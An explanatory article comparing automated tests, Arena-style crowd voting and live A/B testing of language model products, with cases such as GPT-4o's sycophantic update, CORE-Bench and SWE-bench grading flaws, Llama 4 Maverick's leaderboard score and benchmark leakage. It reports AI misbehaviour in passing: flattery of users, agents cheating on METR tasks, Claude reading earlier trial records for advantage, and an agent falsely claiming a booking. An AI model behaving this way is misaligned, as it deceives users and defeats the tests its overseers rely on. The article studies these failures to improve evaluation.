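# Automated, crowdsourced and live evaluation of language model products: what each can and cannot catch

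## How a language model product is tested before and after release

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text and writes text in response to what a person types. Companies build products on such models, such as chat assistants, tools that write software, and agents, which also act for the user by calling other programs, for instance to issue a refund. Their teams change these products often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT assistant. With every change, a team has to find out whether the product got better or worse. It can run automated tests before release, collect votes from a crowd of people comparing answers, or measure what users do once they have the new version.

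Language models are harder to check than ordinary software. A function that adds sales tax to a price is either right or wrong, and it returns the same number every time. O'Reilly's *Evals Are Not All You Need* points out that users can type anything into a language model, the same question can produce different answers, and the process that produces them is opaque. A correct reply can also be bad, for example if it buries the one sentence the customer needed.

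### The model and the harness

Users interact with the model only through a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, decides how much of the earlier conversation it receives, and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. The standing instructions written by the product team are called the system prompt. Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, is a harness. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, anyone who tests an agent is testing the harness and the model together.

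A product can therefore get worse while its model stays exactly the same. In the spring of 2026 users complained that Claude Code had declined, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, all of them outside the model:

- On March 4 engineers lowered a default setting that governs how long the model reasons before it answers, because long reasoning made the screen appear frozen.
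- On March 26 they shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had sat idle for an hour. A bug made the harness clear it again on every later turn, and the assistant became forgetful and repetitive.
- On April 16 they added a line to the system prompt that capped final replies at 100 words unless the task needed more.

The company had tested the word limit for several weeks and seen no harm. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. They removed the word limit on April 20.

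The systems that run a model can also cause faults in its answers. Anthropic serves Claude on three families of chips. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults from August and September 2025 that came entirely from these systems. A wrong setting on one family of servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A separate routing error sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. This error affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour.

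### One change, seen three ways

Suppose an online shop has a support assistant that handles lost parcels and refunds. Its replies are about 180 words long, and the team would like to halve that. An engineer adds a line to the system prompt asking for short replies, leaving the model and tools unchanged. The shop must then decide whether to release the change.

An **automated evaluation**, or eval, gives a model or agent set inputs and scores the results by program, without real users. The shop's engineers might collect 300 past customer messages and run each through the old prompt and the new one, several times over because the answers vary. A grader, which can be code, a model or a person, then scores the results. Some graders are a few lines of code that count words or check the shop's database for the refund. The database check is useful because an agent can say it has booked a flight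 when no reservation exists, an example Anthropic gives. For looser questions, such as whether the reply explains how to send the item back, the engineers can use an LLM judge, a second language model that applies written criteria. They also keep the transcripts, the full records of each run, so a person can read what went wrong.

Gurgu and Messikh's *Delta evaluation* describes a system at the customer service company Ada that replays recent customer conversations through a changed prompt or model. A cheaper stage first sets aside the pairs of new and baseline results that it can show to be equivalent, and an LLM judge then compares the remaining pairs.

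The shop would learn from such a test how much shorter the replies are, how many refunds still go through, and how often the replies now leave out the return deadline. It would not learn whether customers understand the shorter replies, because the grading criteria reflect the engineers' own guess about that.

**Crowdsourced evaluation** ranks models by the judgements of many volunteers on prompts they write themselves. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the main platform, Arena, in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it was later renamed LMArena before taking its current name. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor picks the better answer, declares a tie or rejects both. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported more than 240,000 votes after several months of operation in *Chatbot Arena*. The site reveals the models' names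 only after the vote, and votes cast with the names showing do not count towards the ranking (Arena, *FAQ*). A statistical model turns the votes into scores.

A shop can't test its support assistant on the public site, but it could use the same format by showing volunteers a long reply and a short one, unlabelled, and asking which they prefer just after reading them. These volunteers aren't waiting for a missing parcel or a refund, so they have little reason to notice if the short reply leaves out a step that matters three days later.

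**Live evaluation** measures a product with its real users. In an A/B test, its most rigorous form, the shop randomly assigns customers to the old version or the new one, then compares how many in each group write again about the same problem and how many ask for a human. Because assignment is random, only the prompt and chance can explain a difference between the groups. The team would also watch guardrail metrics, such as cancelled orders, which the change is not meant to improve but might make worse.

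Live evaluation also includes simpler practices. A team can monitor errors, read complaints and thumbs-down ratings, or start with a canary release, which sends a small share of traffic to the new version to spot faults early. These practices show what customers did or how they felt, but reveal less about why. If more customers write back, for example, someone still has to read the conversations to find the reason.

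Sources differ on what counts as an eval. *AI Evals*, a practitioners' guide, counts online experiments as a way to run an eval, while Anthropic lists A/B testing as a separate method. The narrower usage, which excludes these experiments, is more convenient here because the dispute is largely about whether tests without users can replace experiments with users.

### Inputs, judges, delay and cost

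| | Automated evaluation | Crowdsourced evaluation | Live evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the inputs?** | The team, in advance | Volunteers, who type what they like | Customers, who bring their own problems |
| **Who judges the result?** | Code or an LLM judge, by criteria the team wrote | Volunteers, by their own taste | Users, through what they do next or the ratings some of them leave |
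| **When does the answer arrive?** | Often the same day | When enough votes have come in | After days or weeks for an A/B test, sooner for an obvious fault |
| **Who bears the cost of a failure?** | The team, in staff time and computing | Volunteers, who read a poor answer | Users who received the worse version |

The choice of inputs limits what a team can discover. Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and warns that tests unlike real usage can create false confidence. The shop's 300 messages come from customers who were getting the old, long replies. Shorter replies may prompt follow-up questions that those customers never had to ask. Volunteers on Arena bring more variety, and LMArena reported that about 70% of each month's prompts were new, which makes it hard for a developer to prepare a model for them. But few of those prompts will concern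 the shop's returns policy. Customers using the live product ask the questions the shop needs to test, but their messages arrive without correct answers, so the replies are harder to score.

Human judges' standards can also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million blind Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes that rejected both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair, against an average share of 17.1%. Voters' choices between the two models showed no such drift in 2024. A shop could therefore see its assistant's thumbs-down rate rise over a year even if the assistant had not changed. An A/B test should be less affected, because both groups of customers judge during the same weeks.

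Faults do more harm the later they are found. If the automated test reveals that the product leaves out a return deadline, an engineer spends an afternoon fixing it, but if the fault isn't found until the A/B test, some customers have already missed the deadline. A canary release exposes fewer people to faults, but it also gives the team less data, so a fault that affects one conversation in a hundred may not show up.

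### Ranking models and deciding a release

Much confusion about testing comes from mixing up two decisions. One is which model is generally stronger at mathematics, writing or whatever people happen to ask. The other is whether to ship one change to one product. Husain and Shankar (2025) note in *What are AI Evals?* that the word "evals" usually has one of two meanings, and most people first meet it as a name for benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Their own definition concerns products, where an eval shows whether a system is doing what its makers want.

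A benchmark score may carry almost no information about a product. *AI Evals* gives the example of an agent that cancels orders. Its makers need to know whether it picked the right order and waited for the cancellation to succeed before telling the customer it had. A high score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, or Terminal-Bench, a set of technical computer tasks, helps them little because neither benchmark has access to their systems.

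Arena's crowdsourced leaderboard could likewise help the shop decide which models to try. It cannot help the shop decide whether to use shorter replies, because both versions of the assistant run on the same model and so have the same place in the ranking. An A/B test on the shop's customers might settle reply length but still be a poor guide to which model is better in general, because it covers one harness, one kind of customer and a narrow set of problems.

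For the companies that make the models, the two decisions are more closely related. Their product may be a general chat assistant, and a crowd that asks it about anything is fairly similar to its actual users. LMArena lets developers enter unreleased models under codenames and use the votes to choose which version to release, which gives them a reason to build models that win votes.

### What should decide a release

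Few people in this field would rely on a single method. Anthropic calls automated tests "the first line of defense" and recommends monitoring, A/B tests, user feedback and human review alongside them. People in the field disagree about which evidence to base decisions on when a team cannot have all of it, or when the results conflict.

Teams often lack evidence when they need to make a decision. A shop with a few hundred support conversations a week may wait months for an A/B test to separate a modest effect from chance, and in that time it will want to change the assistant again. Large companies face the same pressure. In November 2026, engineers at the music streaming company Spotify published a post about teams that want to skip slow A/B tests and decide from automated evaluations alone.

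Conflict between the methods is rarer and harder to resolve. The shop's tests might pass while volunteers prefer the long replies and the A/B test finds no change in repeat contacts. OpenAI faced a real conflict in April 2025 over an update to GPT-4o. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some of the expert testers who try each model by hand felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and the A/B test and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The new version was markedly sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them at the expense of their interests, and the company began to withdraw it within days.

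There are three main views on which kind of evaluation should carry the most weight. Makers of evaluation software favor automated evaluations. Li and Goyal (2025), who work for one such company, Braintrust, advise teams in *A/B testing can't keep up with AI* to use them instead of A/B tests wherever possible. LMArena and the developers who test models there put most trust in the preferences of a large, varied public because, they argue, these reflect how people actually use AI. Companies that have long run experiments on their own users base their final decisions on those experiments. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* says that automated evaluations should come before the experiment, not replace it.

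## The case for automated tests as the main check

The shop's engineers can run a suite of automated tests every time they edit the prompt, without waiting for an A/B test or sending customers bad replies. Each run starts from the same messages and database, so if fewer refunds go through, the cause is either the edit or chance, and more runs will show which.

According to Anthropic, engineers without such a suite tend to be left guessing whether users are right when they report that an agent feels worse. They wait for complaints, reproduce a fault by hand, fix it and hope the fix broke nothing else. With a suite, they could run the old and new versions on the same few hundred cases and find, for example, that refunds now succeed in 88% of runs instead of 94%. Claude Code's engineers began with feedback from colleagues and outside users. Later they wrote tests for narrow behaviors such as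 concise replies and file edits, and then for over-engineering, which means building more than the user asked for.

Anthropic estimates that a team with automated tests can adopt a new model in days, while a team without them faces weeks of testing. Anthropic sells models and so gains from quick upgrades, but its reasoning is sound. Writing tests also requires a team to define success, so two engineers who read the same specification differently will discover it early.

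Li and Goyal, who work for a seller of evaluation software, argue for replacing A/B tests because language models have made it much faster to produce variants. When each version of a welcome screen took weeks of design and programming, a company had only two or three to compare. A language model can produce twenty, or one for every user, which is too many for A/B tests to compare. They would still use A/B tests for parts of a product that don't involve AI, and for questions such as how a slower model affects users.

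This is a good argument for screening, since a team with twenty candidate prompts needs a quick way to discard most of them. But it doesn't establish that the prompt with the best score will serve users best. Li and Goyal also imagine a product that updates itself every 30 minutes in response to feedback from real users, which is a form of live evaluation.

### From a task to a score

One test of the shop's assistant consists of an input and a definition of success. A customer writes that a $40 parcel never arrived, the database lists the parcel as lost, and the shop's policy allows a refund. The assistant succeeds if it confirms who the customer is, refunds $40 and explains when the money will arrive.

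A program called the evaluation harness sets up a fresh copy of the database and sends the message to the assistant, which runs with its usual prompt and tools. If the conversation needs several turns, a second language model plays the customer. The engineers run several attempts, called trials, and the harness saves the transcript and final database state from each.

Graders then check the results. One looks in the database for a $40 refund to the right customer, another searches the transcript for the identity check, and a third assesses the explanation. The team can require every check to pass or combine the results into a weighted score. Anthropic favors partial credit on tasks with several parts, because an assistant that identifies the problem and the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately.

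Husain and Shankar's guide *AI Evals* recommends scoring each check as pass or fail, because reviewers disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 out of 5 and often pick a middle value to avoid a hard decision. To measure gradual progress, a team can split a quality into separate checks, such as whether each of five expected facts appears in the reply. If managers want a single number, the guide suggests reporting the share of examples that pass every check.

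Code is the cheapest grader. It can search for a phrase, run a program's tests or look up a database record, and it gives the same verdict each time. But it rejects good answers that its writer didn't foresee. A check for "within 14 days" will reject "in two weeks". An LLM judge can accept both and can assess whether an explanation is clear, but it costs more, its verdicts vary, and a team must compare them with human graders' verdicts before trusting it. Human experts' grades are the standard for checking the other two, though few teams can afford to have experts grade every run. Both guides therefore advise using code wherever a rule can settle the question.

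There is less agreement about whether to grade an agent's steps or only its result. Anthropic warns against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, since agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers didn't expect. Arize, another seller of evaluation software, recommends grading both in *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a post based on a talk by Anthropic's Marius Buleandra. An agent may reach the right result after issuing risky commands or retrying until an attempt happens to work. The shop can reconcile the two approaches by grading only the steps that matter in themselves. The assistant can read either the order or the policy first, but a refund without an identity check is a failure even when the money reaches the right person.

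### Choosing the tasks

Anthropic recommends a first suite of 20 to 50 real failures, which is enough early on because early changes have large effects. If a new prompt raises the number of passes from 15 out of 40 to 30, the improvement is clear without a bigger sample. Changes to a mature product have smaller effects, so detecting them takes more tasks or harder ones. The first tasks can come from the bug tracker, the support queue and the checks that engineers already do by hand. Each task should be clear enough that two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and should come with a reference solution that passes all the graders, which proves that the task is possible.

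Husain and Shankar begin with error analysis. Someone who knows the customers reads real conversations, notes anything that went wrong, sorts the notes into kinds of failure and counts how many fall into each. They advise reading at least 30 conversations before letting a model suggest problems, because its guesses can bias the reader. They also advise continuing through about 100 or more, until new conversations stop revealing new failures. Many of the problems are simple bugs that the team can fix without writing a test. In their own projects, they have spent 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation, most of it on understanding failures. Building a good suite therefore takes a lot of skilled work, even though the suite may be cheap to run.

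The two guides also disagree about when to write the tests. Anthropic recommends writing them before the agent can pass them, so that they define the planned feature. *AI Evals* generally advises against this: "You can't anticipate what will break." It makes an exception for constraints that a team can state exactly, such as never mentioning a competitor. The choice depends on how much the team knows in advance. The shop can write a test for its refund limit on the first day, but it can't list all the ways a short reply might confuse someone.

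As a suite grows, it usually divides into two:

- **A capability suite** contains tasks the agent often fails, so that the team can see whether it is improving. The pass rate should start low.
- **A regression suite** contains tasks the agent already handles, including old bugs that the team has fixed. The pass rate should stay close to 100%, and a drop means that something has broken.

A pass rate of 70% is therefore useful in a capability suite and alarming in a regression suite. Once an agent reliably passes a capability task, the team can move that task to the regression suite. Descript, which makes an agent for editing video, runs the two suites separately. Because a regression suite runs so often, *AI Evals* recommends keeping it small, often about 100 examples, and grading it mainly with code.

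### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose the shop's assistant completes a refund in 75% of trials. Whether that is good enough depends on how many chances it gets. Two measures cover the extremes. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all *k* succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

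pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

With *p* = 0.75, the two soon move apart:

| Attempts (*k*) | At least one succeeds (pass@k) | All succeed (pass^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 98.4% | 42.2% |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 5.6% |

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits a programmer who can generate ten versions of a function and keep one that works. A shop that uses an assistant to handle refunds should look at pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, because each customer gets one attempt and expects it to work. The assistant would need to succeed on about 97% of attempts to have a 75% chance of getting ten customers in a row their refunds.

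A team should calculate these figures for each task and then average them, since some tasks are much harder than others. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research group METR, reports results for an agent running GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on that last third, its average success rate would be 50%, and the formula would give a 12.5% chance of three successes in a row, while calculating task by task gives 37.5%.

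### Harms that nobody may try on users

Some failures are too serious to measure on customers. A fault might, for example, make the assistant reveal one customer's address to another in one out of 10,000 conversations. A canary release covering 5,000 conversations would have a 61% chance of missing it, and otherwise the shop would learn of it only after someone's address had leaked. An engineer who suspects the fault can instead write a message that might trigger it and send it to the assistant hundreds of times, using a database of invented customers.

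*AI Evals* exempts tests for such harms from its general advice to retire expensive tests that always pass. For example, a check that a legal assistant doesn't disclose confidential information should run before every release, even if it uses an expensive judge and has never failed. The guide also advises teams to trigger a failure at least once before writing a test for it, so that they don't spend time on imaginary dangers. Invented messages, however, can't show how common a failure is in real use.

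Agents that act on important systems need a full simulated environment for testing. Buleandra recalled a startup whose agent diagnoses and repairs faults in server clusters. No customer would agree to have its servers broken for an A/B test. The startup hoped for a shortcut to a test environment, but the practical solution was to build a simulated cluster, fill it with realistic data, reproduce real kinds of outage and allow everything to be reset to a known state.

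A test suite is also the only practical way to check one change against hundreds of past failures. If the shop has fixed 400 bugs and the new prompt brings back three of them, each affecting a handful of customers a month, the averages in an A/B test would hardly change. A regression suite runs all 400 cases and shows which three failed.

### Faults inside the tests

These advantages depend on the tests being right, and experienced teams have got them wrong. In late 2025, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce results from scientific papers using the papers' code and data. The same model soon scored 95%, and the benchmark's maintainers explain the difference in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The largest gain came when Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the model in Claude Code instead of the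 benchmark's standard harness, which raised the score to 78%. The maintainers then found eight tasks on which the model's correct answers had been marked wrong. They removed a ninth task because it needed a dataset that was no longer online.

Some of the grading errors came from a reasonable method of setting the range of accepted answers. The maintainers had run each task three times and accepted any answer within the range that those runs predicted. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range contained only that number, and the grader rejected answers that differed slightly. Anthropic mentions an answer of 96.12 that failed because the correct answer was listed as 96.124991…. Few people noticed such errors when the best agents scored around 20%, since most failures were real. Once agents become strong, someone has to check the remaining failures by hand.

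A product team should test its agent in the harness that customers will use, because results from another harness may not carry over. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher in the benchmark's standard harness than in Claude Code, while the newer Opus 4.5 scored higher in Claude Code.

Careful review beforehand doesn't remove every bad task. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real projects, and three engineers reviewed each before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The rate in the whole set is probably lower, since the auditors picked problems the model had struggled with. One test required a function named `get_annotation`,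 which the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used a different name failed. A second correct solution, written by someone who hadn't seen the first, would have exposed the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

Some METR tasks told an agent to reach a stated score, but the grader required it to exceed that score. According to Anthropic, models such as Claude lost points for following the instruction, while models that ignored the stated goal did better. The remedy is to include everything the grader checks in the task description and to run a solution that exactly meets the target. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports removing 15 tasks from its suite and updating 53, generally because the description was confusing,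 the scoring had errors, or an agent could easily get the points without doing the work.

Sometimes an agent fails a test because it did better than the test's designer expected. On a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result, and the grader marked this as a failure. Someone who reads the transcript can see that the agent helped the customer, but then has to decide whether the company would approve. A shop might not want its assistant to look for gaps in the refund policy, even on a customer's behalf.

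Teams tend to investigate disappointing scores, but checking only the failures can only push a score up, so good results need the same attention. Buleandra once tested a newer model on an eval for a data analysis agent, and it beat its predecessor by nine points. He was about to send the result to Anthropic's researchers when he opened the transcripts. The newer model tended to add LIMIT clauses to its database queries, which restrict the number of rows returned. This happened to avoid a defect in the harness that had lowered the older model's score. After he fixed the harness, much of the gain disappeared. The Arize post recommends comparing the two versions' transcripts side by side to find where they diverge before announcing an improvement.

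Deliberate shortcuts can distort a score even more. In July 2026 the technology news site eWeek reported on METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR estimated that the longest tasks the model could handle were 11.3 hours long if attempts classified as cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR normally runs each task six times, flags suspicious runs with software and by hand, and has several people review them. This is expensive and is one reason its evaluations take at least a week or two. A team with simpler tasks can do much of the same work by making the graders hard to cheat and reading a sample of the passing attempts.

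#### One-sided, saturated and leaked tests

A test suite can encourage the wrong behavior even when every task in it is fair. If every task rewards a web search, the agent that searches for everything gets the best score. Anthropic's engineers faced this problem with search in the Claude app. They tested both questions that need a search, such as today's weather, and questions the model can answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right still took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests. The shop's tests likewise need to include both customers who deserve a refund and customers who don't.

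A capability suite also stops showing improvement once an agent passes every solvable task, which is called saturation. Even before then, large gains in ability can look like small gains in score because only the hardest tasks are left. METR has warned on its page since May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Teams usually add harder tasks and run the old ones less often, or keep the old ones as a regression suite if they cost little to run. Scores from before and after such a change aren't directly comparable, so *AI Evals* suggests tracking long-term progress with product measures such as how many customers leave.

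Another weakness of public tests is contamination, meaning that their questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* measured this in four base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer.

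Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a spelling mistake in one of them. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. Two of the others lost only 1.5 and 1.3 points. The adjusted scores are lower bounds, because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them.

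The same researchers ran two finished models as agents on 89 programming tasks and then on altered versions of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks were harder. But on 14.3% of the tasks in another benchmark, Kimi's output included rules that appeared only in hidden tests, compared with 1.6% for its predecessor.

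Private tasks are the best protection, and this favors product teams, since data like the shop's customer messages is unlikely to be in any model's training data. Answers can still leak between trials. In some of its own tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the saved history of earlier trials, so each trial should start from a clean environment. Engineers can also adjust a prompt until it passes all 300 messages but does no better on anything else. Setting some messages aside for a final check guards against this, and *AI Evals* recommends the same precaution for tuning LLM judges.

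### What nobody thought to include

A test suite can grade everything it covers correctly and still omit important requirements. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, worked on real issues from software projects. It passed the tests written by the projects' maintainers on 38% of the issues. People reviewed a subset of its changes by hand and found none ready to merge as it stood. The code often did the main job, but the tests covered only part of what the maintainers would require before accepting a change.

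Later models write better code, but the gap between the tests and the full requirements doesn't depend on the model. The tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release the GPT-4o update of April 2025 didn't include one for sycophancy, so flattery could not lower the scores. Often a team doesn't know a requirement until it sees it broken. *AI Evals* describes a support agent that hands refund requests to a human, as the company's policy requires. The agent would satisfy any check based on the policy, and a reviewer might realise only after reading a few conversations that the process frustrates customers. The team can then add a test, but some customers will already have gone through the process.

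## The case for crowdsourced votes, and how a public ranking can be distorted

A company's tests cover only the problems its staff think of. On Arena, anyone can enter any prompt and vote for the better of two models' answers, so the prompts can include requests the staff would miss. For example, a visitor might want a condolence note for the family of a neighbor she quarreled with last year. An engineer is unlikely to put that request in a test suite, and no answer key could settle which of two notes is better. The visitor can judge because she knew the neighbor and has to sign the note. The site hides the models' names until she has voted, so she can't simply pick the company she likes.

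Comparing two notes is also easier for her than scoring them. Chiang and colleagues, who built the platform, expected that a large crowd would never agree on a grading scale. One person might give an answer 7 out of 10 and another might give it 5, but both can say which of two answers they prefer.

In 2024 the same researchers checked the quality of the crowd's prompts and votes. A program sorted the prompts by subject into 600 clusters, from poetry to medical questions, and the largest held only 1% of the prompts. To check the votes, the researchers took random comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and each of two weaker models. They gave the answers, without the models' names, to Berkeley graduate students, who spent three to five minutes on each pair and looked up the facts. The voters agreed with these experts in 73–83% of cases. The experts agreed with each other in 79% of cases for one pair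 of models and 90% for the other.

Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters missing factual errors, which made the stronger model look less dominant than it was. Voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13b, a small model from Meta, in 81% of battles, while the two experts preferred it in 87% and 89%. All of these models are now obsolete, and errors in a strong model's answers are usually harder to spot, so voters and experts could well agree less often today.

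Voting has grown since early 2024, when the site collected 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day. By September 2025, LMArena reported more than two million votes a month from over three million monthly users. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) put the total at more than 10 million votes by June 2026. That is probably far too low, since nine months at the September rate would produce 18 million. In October 2026, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported Arena's claim of tens of millions of visitors a month (*短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*).

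### From a vote to a score

Arena picks the two models for each battle, and at least one of them must be publicly available. A visitor who can't decide after the first answers can keep sending messages to both models until she votes. Software filters out conversations that mention a model's or company's name, since those votes weren't blind.

Arena then has to turn the votes into a single list. It can't just count wins, because some models face stronger opponents than others. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also ranks sports teams and players of video games. Each model *i* has a score *R*ᵢ, and the difference between two scores gives the chance that one model beats the other:

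P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ)/400))

The software looks for the set of scores that makes the observed votes most probable. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 50 points to every model's score would change nothing. The scores also predict results between models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B in 64% of battles and B beats C in 64%, then A scores 100 points above B and 200 above C, and the formula predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time.

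Most gaps near the top of a leaderboard are much smaller than that:

| Gap in score | Expected wins for the higher model | Direct votes needed to confirm the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 64.0% | about 50 |
| 10 points | 51.4% | about 4,600 |
| 2 points | 50.3% | about 116,000 |

The last column shows how many votes between the two models, excluding ties, would shrink the margin of error to the size of the lead. Battles against other opponents also narrow the margin, so Arena needs somewhat fewer direct votes than this. But if first place leads second by only 2 points, a visitor who tried both models on 1,000 prompts would, on average, prefer the leader about 503 times.

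Arena's ranking code calculates a 95% confidence interval for each score. If Arena repeated the process many times with new voters and prompts from the same population, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score that unlimited voting would produce. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to enter the list. Against evenly matched opponents, 1,000 votes give an interval of roughly 22 points either way, and 3,000 give about 12. Halving the interval takes four times as many votes.

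The founding paper ranked each model at one plus the number of models whose entire interval lay above its own. Suppose A scores 1500 ± 6, B scores 1498 ± 7 and C scores 1485 ± 5. The intervals for A and B overlap, so they share first place. C's interval ends at 1490, below both of the others, so C comes third.

The intervals account for chance in the votes but not for biases that voters share, which Arena has to find and correct separately. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its chats with a single model into battles partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that voters in these battles favored the answer on the left, and also favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry calculation before relying on these votes. It also publishes rankings that adjust for the length and formatting of answers,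 a correction it calls style control.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which went straight to second place on the leaderboard with a score of 1417. Digital Watch's *Meta faces backlash over Llama 4 release* reports that researchers then noticed in Meta's documentation that the ranked model was an "experimental" version tuned for conversation. The public couldn't download that version.

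LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to suit human preferences. Meta's announcement, also quoted by Willison, did credit the score to "an experimental chat version", but few readers would have guessed that this was a different model from the one on offer.

LMArena then released more than 2,000 of the battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) notes that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to Techedt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

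Voters really did prefer the chattier answers, but the version of Maverick they rated was not available to the public. A company that chose Maverick because it ranked second would have installed a different version, which ranked 32nd.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problems went well beyond one mislabeled model. They combined records of two million battles between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena, and they disclosed this. They began studying the platform after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few battles.

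"The Leaderboard Illusion" used about 5,800 random battles, collected from Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025, to see which models developers were testing in private. It identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and 10 from Google, but found none from universities. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for questions about images. A developer could test all its variants, see the scores and release only the best one.

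This practice raises scores even when all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer enters ten copies of one model, and chance typically moves each copy's score about 10 points up or down. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten scores will on average be about 15 points above the model's true score. With 27 copies, it will be about 20 points above. A 20-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 52.9%, an advantage too small for users to notice, but it can move a model above several rivals in the ranking.

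Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. Without telling the organizers, they entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model that answers questions about images. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

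LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, since each interval extended about 20 points in either direction. But it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who is allowed to publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

LMArena was more convincing about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena pointed out that the result depended on how widely the simulated scores varied, which the researchers had chosen themselves. Luck alone would add 100 points with ten copies only if the typical error were about 65 points, several times what Arena's intervals imply.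 LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said even this would fade as new votes arrived.

Much larger gains are possible if the variants really differ, as the two versions of Cohere's larger model may have. Choosing the best one is then sensible product development. LMArena defended the practice on these grounds in a statement quoted by The Decoder, arguing that everyone benefits if private tests help developers build models that suit the tastes of millions. This argument holds as long as Arena's voters want the same things as the people who will use the model. Experimental Maverick shows how far a developer can climb the ranking by tuning a model for the voters.

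In its first public reply, LMArena stressed that it published only the score of the model a developer eventually released. Willison was disappointed by the reply and thought it skipped over a point in the paper. This policy stops a company from advertising a model it never ships, but the company can still ship whichever variant scored highest.

LMArena also denied favoring large companies. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025. Singh and colleagues, however, describe the policy in their paper as one that only some developers seemed to know about. Even under the same rule, a large laboratory gets more attempts, because a small one rarely has 27 finished variants to enter.

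### Prompts as training data

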